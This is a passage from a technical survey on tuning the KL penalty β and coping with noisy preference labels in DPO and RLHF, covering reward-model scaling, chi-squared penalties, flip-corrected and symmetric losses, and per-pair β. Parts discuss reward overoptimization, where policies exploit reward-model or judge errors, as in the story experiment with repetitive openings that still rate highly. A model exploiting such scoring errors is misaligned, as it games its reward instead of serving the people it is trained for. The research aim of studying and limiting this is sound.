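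The pattern appeared much sooner in experiments. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and smaller models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from its preferences. The comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers each, so M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers and used the learned model to pick the best of N, which gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N. They then recorded the highest true reward at any N.

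For the smallest model, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak reward. A curve based on ln M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, because ln M and √(ln M) are nearly proportional over this range. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3 and 57.1 percent. The results were similar when a reweighted policy of the form π_ref × exp(r/β) replaced best-of-N selection.

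To test the effect of noise, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6 percent of them. That rate implies a Brier noise floor between 0.17 and 0.22, higher than the 0.143 for the research reports. The square-root curve still explained between 94.7 and 96.3 percent of the variation. For the smallest model, the ln M curve fit slightly better, but not significantly.

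These experiments support the predicted growth in reward but do not test the budget rule. The researchers found the best N by measuring the true reward, which a developer cannot do, and they did not check whether a budget of ln(fM) would have been near the peak. They also used labels from a reward model instead of people, and they did not train a policy.

In Clason's classification, this is an a priori rule, because it uses the number of labels and an assumption about the true rewards, but not the labels themselves. It resembles the rule λ = δ, with the amount of data in place of the noise level. It also has the same weakness, since nobody knows the right constant or the value of f for real prompts. It may be more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. If 6 nats were best with 10,000 labels, the two formulas would give between 7.2 and 8.3 nats with 100,000.

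The theory also suggests that fitting the reward model carefully makes the choice of β less critical. In the proof, each answer's score is its expected true reward given the labels. The policy's learned reward therefore equals its true reward on average, and an excessive budget neither helps nor harms. Overoptimization can occur only when scores lack this property, for example when a high score rests on one doubtful label. A good fitting penalty shrinks such scores toward the average.

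### Whether KL divergence is the right penalty

A KL budget limits the average logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. Huang and colleagues argue that this is too weak a limit, because errors in the reward model grow with the ratio itself. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the score gaps for pairs of answers from the reference policy. For answers from another policy π, the average error can be as large as about

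ε × √C, where C is the average of π/π_ref over answers drawn from π

C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer one time in a million, and the trained policy gives it 10 percent of the time. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but C is about 10,000. Suppose also that the reward model scores this answer too high by 2 and makes no other mistakes. The typical error under the reference policy is then 0.002, while the trained policy's average reward is too high by 0.2, a hundred times as much.

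Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Repeating the derivation of DPO with both penalties gives

r(y) = β × (π(y)/π_ref(y) + ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))) + constant

χPO differs from DPO only in the extra ratio added to the logarithm, so implementing it means changing one line of code. When rewards span a range R, the KL penalty alone allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). With both penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For a range of 2 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

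They illustrate the effect with four answers and n labels. One answer is safe, has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth answer has a reward of 0 and makes up the rest. There is a substantial chance that neither rare answer appears in the labeled data, and the fitted model may then confuse the good one with the bad one.

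With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, their formulas imply that the KL-penalized policy gives the bad answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent after adding the chi-squared penalty. The KL-penalized policy does better with a larger β. At the best β, about 0.145, the policy's average reward is only 0.03 below that of the safe answer, but the shortfall is 0.003 with both penalties and β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that in some problems no β makes DPO work well.

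Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy, whose average ratio to the reference is C. Apart from constants, the shortfall in true reward is at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The middle term is the bias from staying near the reference, and the last term is the harm from trusting wrong scores. The best β is ε/√C. A developer can't compute this because C depends on the unknown best policy, but can still set β proportional to ε, which shrinks like 1/√n. This is again an a priori rule with the same form as λ = δ, and Huang and colleagues say they see no clear way to choose the best β from the data.

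The noise floor could still be used indirectly in the formula, though Huang and colleagues do not propose this. The reward model's Brier score on held-out labels, minus the floor, estimates the squared error of its probabilities. If the difference is 0.0025, the probabilities are typically off by 0.05, which for pairs near p = 0.73 means an error of about 0.25 in the score gap. That error could be used as ε. It would show how β should change when the reward model improves, but not how large β should be, because the constants in the theorem grow exponentially with the range of rewards. With 10,000 doubly labeled pairs, the floor is also too uncertain to measure an error much smaller than the one in this example.

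Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate with both penalties (%) | Win rate with DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The same β pulls the policy more strongly toward the reference when there are two penalties, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of regularization. The difference between the two methods' best results is also within the margin of error. The experiment suggests that the chi-squared penalty makes a badly chosen β less harmful, but not that it improves results when β is chosen well.

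Other results are more favorable to KL penalties. Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that maximizing the fitted reward with a KL penalty, without extra caution about uncertain answers, falls short of the best KL-penalized policy by an amount proportional to 1/n after n comparisons. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) considers a different goal, finding the single best answer to each prompt. He proves that the expected loss from choosing the top-scored answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If the system keeps collecting new labels as it learns, the total loss stays bounded however long this continues.

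These results hold β fixed, which largely explains why they don't conflict with those of Huang and colleagues. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the policy in Kang's analysis can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to e^(2/β). This factor is constant for a fixed β, so it doesn't affect how fast the loss falls as data accumulate, but it is enormous when β is small. Kang also assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats all others by some minimum margin, which is doubtful for long texts, where changing one word may barely matter.

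When the labels come from a fixed dataset, Kang's result also doesn't require choosing β, because the top-scored answer depends only on the reward model. A developer who wants a policy that writes good answers by itself still has to choose β.

### A balancing rule for the budget

Lepskii's balancing principle may suit this problem better than the discrepancy principle because it doesn't use a residual. The following version for KL budgets is a sketch, without a proof or an experimental test.

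1. Split the labels in two and train a reward model on each half. Use the first model to train policies with increasing budgets, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats.
2. Estimate each policy's gain over the reference with the second reward model. The first would overstate the gain, because the policies favor answers that it scores too high.
3. Bound the error in each estimated gain by ε√C, where ε is the second model's typical error and C is the policy's average ratio to the reference.
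4. Choose the smallest budget for which no larger budget adds more gain than the two error bounds together could explain.

As an idealized case, suppose rewards are normally distributed and ε is 0.05 standard deviations. A policy with budget K then has an estimated gain of √(2K), and √C equals e^K.

| Budget K | Estimated gain | Bound on its error | Extra gain at the next budget | Allowed difference |
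|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 1.17 | 152 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 149 | – | – |

The rule selects 2 nats. Moving from 1 to 2 nats adds more gain than errors in the scores could explain, but beyond 2 the extra gain could come entirely from those errors. If ε were ten times smaller, the rule would select 4 nats. Since the error bound grows like εe^K, the selected budget grows roughly like ln(1/ε). With ε proportional to 1/√M, the budget grows like half the logarithm of M, as in the more cautious formula of Aouad and colleagues. Unlike their rule, this one would depend on the measured quality of the reward model as well as the number of labels.

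The main practical difficulty is estimating C. A few rare answers can dominate the average ratio, and a sample of the policy's answers may miss them, which would make the error bound too small. A developer could instead train several reward models on different subsets of the labels and use their disagreement as the bound. But that would miss any error the models share, such as a high score for a kind of answer that fooled every annotator.

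## What do experiments with noisy preferences show?

Some experiments on noisy preferences vary β without changing the labels. Others flip a chosen share of the labels and compare training methods. The results on β seem to conflict.

### Two sweeps of β with opposite results

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on sums such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383. They kept only problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, then had the same model judge which of two correct solutions was better. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the solution that won the most comparisons over the one that won the fewest. They then tested it on 200 harder sums, with eight attempts at each.

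| β | Correct attempts (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.06 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 6.50 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 38 |
| 2 | 12.81 | 52 |
| 5 | 13.56 | 53 |

Before this training, 10.63 percent of the model's attempts were correct, so training with the three smaller values of β made it worse. Training the model to imitate the correct solutions, without preference labels, gave 14.62 percent, higher than with any value of β.

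*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the reverse in creative writing. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and a language model judge picked the better one for DPO to learn from. A larger judge, called Gold, then rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. The peak rating was 357 at β = 0.1, the largest value tested, and 1122 at β = 0.002, the smallest. With that gap, Gold would pick the β = 0.002 policy's story about 99 percent of the time. Peak ratings rose at each step down in β, except that β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

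The two sweeps overlap only at β = 0.1, which was the worst value in both. Raising β from there improved results in one sweep, and lowering it improved them in the other. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One difference between the studies is the quality of their labels. Hiss and colleagues compared the small model's rankings of solutions with those of a 30-billion-parameter model and found an average rank correlation of only 0.15. Raychev and colleagues trained their judge on Gold's own labels, showed it each pair in both orders and dropped pairs on which its verdicts canceled out. Noisier labels would call for a stronger pull toward the reference policy. Hiss and colleagues suggest this explanation for their result, but they don't report a sweep with better labels. In addition, both solutions in each of their pairs were correct, so DPO pushed the policy away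 from a correct solution regardless of which one was labeled better.

Another difference is that the arithmetic experiment made four passes over a fixed set of pairs, so a wrong label pushed the policy in the same direction each time. The story-writing policy received labels on new stories throughout training, which let the judge respond to whatever the policy had started to write.

The measures of success differ too. A sum has a right answer, but Gold, which rates the stories, is a learned judge from the same model family as the judge used in training. Any errors the two judges share would look like progress. In one setting with β = 0.02, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line. Readers would probably notice this, but Gold still gave the policy a high rating.

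Both sweeps kept the learning rate fixed, at 0.000005 for the sums and 0.000001 for the stories, but the push on each pair, βσ(−βh), depends on β. By the time the log-ratio gap h reaches 5, the push has fallen by 24 percent at β = 0.1 and almost to zero at β = 5. A large β therefore acts partly like early stopping, and the arithmetic runs at β = 0.1 might have done better with a lower learning rate or fewer steps. In the story experiment, the rating at β = 0.1 was still rising when the run ended, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. Separating the effects of β and the learning rate would require varying both, which neither sweep did.

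### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Another approach is to change the loss instead of the penalty. Suppose a fraction η of the labels, chosen at random, are the wrong way round. In 2024, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out what DPO learns from such labels when there are plenty of them. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the fitted probability is

p + (1 − 2p)η

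If one answer is preferred with probability p = 0.73 and labels are flipped at random with probability η = 0.2, the probability that the label favors that answer falls to 0.64, so the score gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57. Random flips bring the answers' scores closer together but don't change their order as long as η is below one half.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed how to remove this bias if η is known:

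corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the recorded label − η × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2η)

For example, suppose the correct label is A, the model scores A higher by 1, and η is 0.2. The log loss on the correct label is 0.31.

| Recorded label | Probability | Ordinary log loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.31 |
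| Standard deviation | | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The corrected loss has the right average but varies more, so it needs more data. Correction multiplies the standard deviation by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.67 at η = 0.2 and 5 at η = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds show that reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many noisy labels as clean ones, which is 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

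Correction also makes overfitting worse when labels are scarce. With the ordinary loss, the gradient that widens a fitted reward gap shrinks as the gap grows. The corrected loss adds a constant η/(1 − 2η) to the size of this gradient, so the size never falls below one third when η is 0.2, and the loss on a single label can fall without limit.

In the earlier example of a hundred pairs with one label each, the best fitted gap with no flips was 0.43, and a penalty of λ times the squared gap produced it at λ = 0.45. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped, each label is weaker evidence and the best gap falls to 0.26. Reaching that gap takes λ = 0.85 with the ordinary loss and λ = 1.5 with the corrected loss. Correction removes a bias that more data would not remove, but it needs a stronger penalty than the ordinary loss does.

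An older method, conservative DPO, adds η times the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. With one label per pair, this limits the fitted gap to 1.39 at η = 0.2, so it acts as regularization. It also increases the bias. With many labels per pair and a true gap of 1, the fitted gap is 0.34, compared with 0.57 for ordinary DPO.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers flipped 40 percent of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model first, the corrected loss raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

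By their formula, 10,000 labels with 40 percent flipped are worth about 400 clean ones. That was apparently enough for a task where only the review's sentiment matters.

### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating η by using a loss whose values for a label and its opposite always add up to a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the fitted gap in the label's direction and K is 1. With a fraction η of labels flipped, the average loss becomes

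(1 − 2η) × clean loss + ηK

Randomly flipping preference labels rescales the sigmoid loss and adds a constant, on average, so the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. When the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, the loss is 0.27 with clean labels and averages 0.36 with 20 percent of labels flipped.

The drawback is that symmetric losses don't preserve the size of the gaps. The expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's score rises, whether people prefer A 73 percent or 95 percent of the time. A reward model trained this way can rank answers, but its scores don't translate into probabilities that a developer could compare with a noise floor. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to earn a higher average reward than the reference policy. The guarantee is modest because the policy also depends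 on the size of the gaps.

They tested several losses on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with one pass over 20,000 training pairs and β = 0.1. They gave the corrected loss the exact fraction of labels they had flipped. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. The table shows these win rates on UltraFeedback.

| Labels flipped (%) | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss | Sigmoid loss |
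|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| 40 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 |

The corrected loss never beat ordinary DPO by more than 0.1 points, and the same was true on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The correction's higher variance may have canceled out its benefit. The stated flip rate may also have been too low, because the original labels already contained errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and researchers then flip 40 percent of all labels at random, 45 percent end up wrong. The correction should then multiply by 10 instead of the 5 that fits a 40 percent error rate.

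The sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 5.2 points at the highest flip rate and by 3.0 points with no added flips. The lead without added flips could mean that the sigmoid loss also handles the errors already in the data. But part of its advantage may come from regularization, because β = 0.1 doesn't hold the policy equally close to the reference under different losses.

Nishimori and colleagues found a larger difference in a synthetic test. Their reward model compared images of handwritten digits, and a higher digit meant a higher reward. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the model ranked 58.3 percent of test pairs correctly when trained with log loss and 70.8 percent when trained with the best symmetric loss. Training lasted a hundred passes, long enough for the model to memorize many flipped labels, so early stopping might have closed much of the gap.

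### Why many wrong labels can do little harm

Im and Li explain why training can still work at a high flip rate η if it stops early. The first gradient steps roughly average the evidence from all the labels. Wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, which leaves a fraction 1 − 2η of the signal, still in the right direction. With 10,000 labels and η = 0.4, that fraction is 0.2, while the random error in the average is about 0.01.

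Their theorem covers DPO and several related losses. It assumes that the model represents prompts as points in two clusters, each with its own correct response, and that training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the clusters are far enough apart and η is below one half by a margin of order √(log N/N), where N is the number of labels, the probability of choosing the wrong response is at most a constant times

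exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

Here d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ for γ = 1. For γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, which guarantees almost nothing. For loosely concentrated clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

They tested the idea by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements that express particular attitudes, with up to half the labels flipped. For one attitude, the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy fell only once the flip rate was fairly high. For another, they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy fell at a much lower flip rate. The pattern was similar when they drew labels from a noise-scale model, in which errors are more common on close calls.

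These results support early stopping, but they concern only which response scores higher. Randomly flipping preference labels can leave every ranking intact and still shrink the score gaps that determine how far the policy moves. The task is also much simpler than comparing long answers, because it involves choosing between two fixed responses to a short statement.

### Adjusting β for each batch or pair

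Several methods let β vary instead of applying one value to all pairs. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best β depends on how different the two answers are. On Anthropic's dialogues, where the answers are often similar in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42 to 33 percent. A larger β helped when they replaced the rejected answers with the output of a small language model, which made the two answers in each pair easier to tell apart.

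Label noise alone would suggest the opposite, because people agree more about clear pairs, so those labels need less regularization. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that easy pairs contain little information and a small β leads to overfitting on them. Their method sets β for each batch of pairs by

β = β₀ × [1 + α × (average reward gap in the batch − running average)]

The reward gaps come from the policy being trained, β₀ is the usual value, and α controls how much β varies.

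*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β for each pair. The method estimates how the policy's odds of giving the preferred answer instead of the rejected one would change if β were slightly smaller or larger, then moves β in the direction that raises those odds. The estimate combines the outputs of the current policy and the reference policy, so it needs no extra training. If it were exact for whole answers, dividing β by c would multiply the policy's shift in log-odds from the reference policy by c. The rule would then depend only on the direction of the shift, lowering β when the policy has moved toward the label and raising β when it has moved away. Lee and colleagues report that their method outperformed β-DPO and most other variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks.

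He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, choose each pair's β before training. Three larger language models rate the size of the difference between the answers and their confidence that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. For a single pair of ratings, the formula is

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A large, clear difference with ratings of 0.8 and 0.9 gets β = 0.22, while a doubtful one with ratings of 0.5 and 0.2 gets β = 0.057. Varying β this way improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of four models, compared with a single well-tuned β.

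To be cautious about a pair, Wu and colleagues raise β, while He and colleagues lower it. Both can be right at different stages of training because the strength of DPO's push on a pair is βσ(−βh).

| Log-ratio gap h | Push at β = 0.03 | Push at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

At first, the pair with the smaller β has a tenth of the other pair's influence. Once the log-ratio gap passes about 10, it has more influence than the other pair. If training continued to the minimum, its log-ratio gap would be ten times as large for the same score gap. Giving doubtful pairs a small β therefore limits their influence only if training stops early.

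A noise-calibrated rule would need measured disagreement between annotators, which none of the three methods uses. Wu's and Lee's rules depend on the policy's current fit, so they have the same weakness as a noise floor calculated from a model's own predictions. A large reward gap may mean that people clearly prefer one answer, or that the policy has memorized a doubtful label. Liang and colleagues' method has a similar problem. It gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also reduces the influence of the correct labels that the policy most needs to learn from.

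The experiments also show that wrong labels are hard to find by their high loss. If people prefer the better answer 60 percent of the time and 30 percent of labels are flipped, the policy's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before DPO's loss reliably separates flipped labels from correct ones.

He's ratings avoid this circularity because they come from outside the policy. A developer could check the ratings by collecting second labels on a sample of pairs. If the ratings are accurate, people should disagree more often on pairs with low ratings.

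### What random flips leave out

Artificial flips hit every pair with the same probability, but human errors depend on what the answers contain. Nishimori and colleagues note that people are more likely to mislabel two similar answers, which does less harm than mislabeling two very different ones. People also share biases. If 60 percent of annotators miss a flaw and always choose the flawed answer, while the rest prefer the sound one 73 percent of the time, the sound answer wins only 29 percent of comparisons. Collecting more labels would not help, and neither would correcting for any flip rate below one half, because that correction never changes which answer ranks higher.

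Hiss and colleagues' work on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, suggests that systematic errors can be worse than random ones. They ranked eight correct solutions to each problem, then trained the model on the full ranking and on imitating the top solution. The model originally got 67.8 percent of test attempts right. Accuracy rose to 70.3 percent with rankings from the 30-billion-parameter judge and fell to 64.6 percent with random rankings. It fell further, to 55.4 percent, with the small model's own rankings, which tended to be the opposite of the larger judge's. DPO was less sensitive, reaching 69.3 percent when trained only on the best and worst solutions from the small model's rankings.

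The overall error rate may also be a poor guide to how much harm labels do. Raychev and colleagues trained some judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer directly. At every model size, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often on stories written by people. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent accuracy.

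One possible explanation, from Raychev and colleagues, is that flipping a label changes the gradient by β times the gradient of h, so the effect of an error depends on the pair. Two judges with equal error rates can therefore train very different policies. The evidence is limited, though, because Gold is a direct judge and may favor policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred the stories from policies trained by direct judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

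None of the methods in these experiments sets a penalty or stopping time by comparing a residual with a noise level. Hiss and colleagues choose the version of the model that does best on separate validation problems, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation. Yet artificial flips would suit a test of the discrepancy principle, because researchers know exactly how much noise they have added. Flips move every probability closer to 0.5 by a factor of 1 − 2η, so a Brier noise floor F becomes

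0.25 − (1 − 2η)² × (0.25 − F)

A floor of 0.143 would rise to 0.211 with 20 percent of labels flipped and to 0.246 with 40 percent.

In the film-review experiment, this leaves little room for a safety factor. The original labels followed the sentiment classifier exactly, so F was zero, and flipping 40 percent of them raised the floor to 0.24. An untrained model's residual is only about 2 percent longer than that noise. With any τ above 1.02, the untrained model would have satisfied the discrepancy principle, even though training with the corrected loss on the same labels matched training on clean ones.
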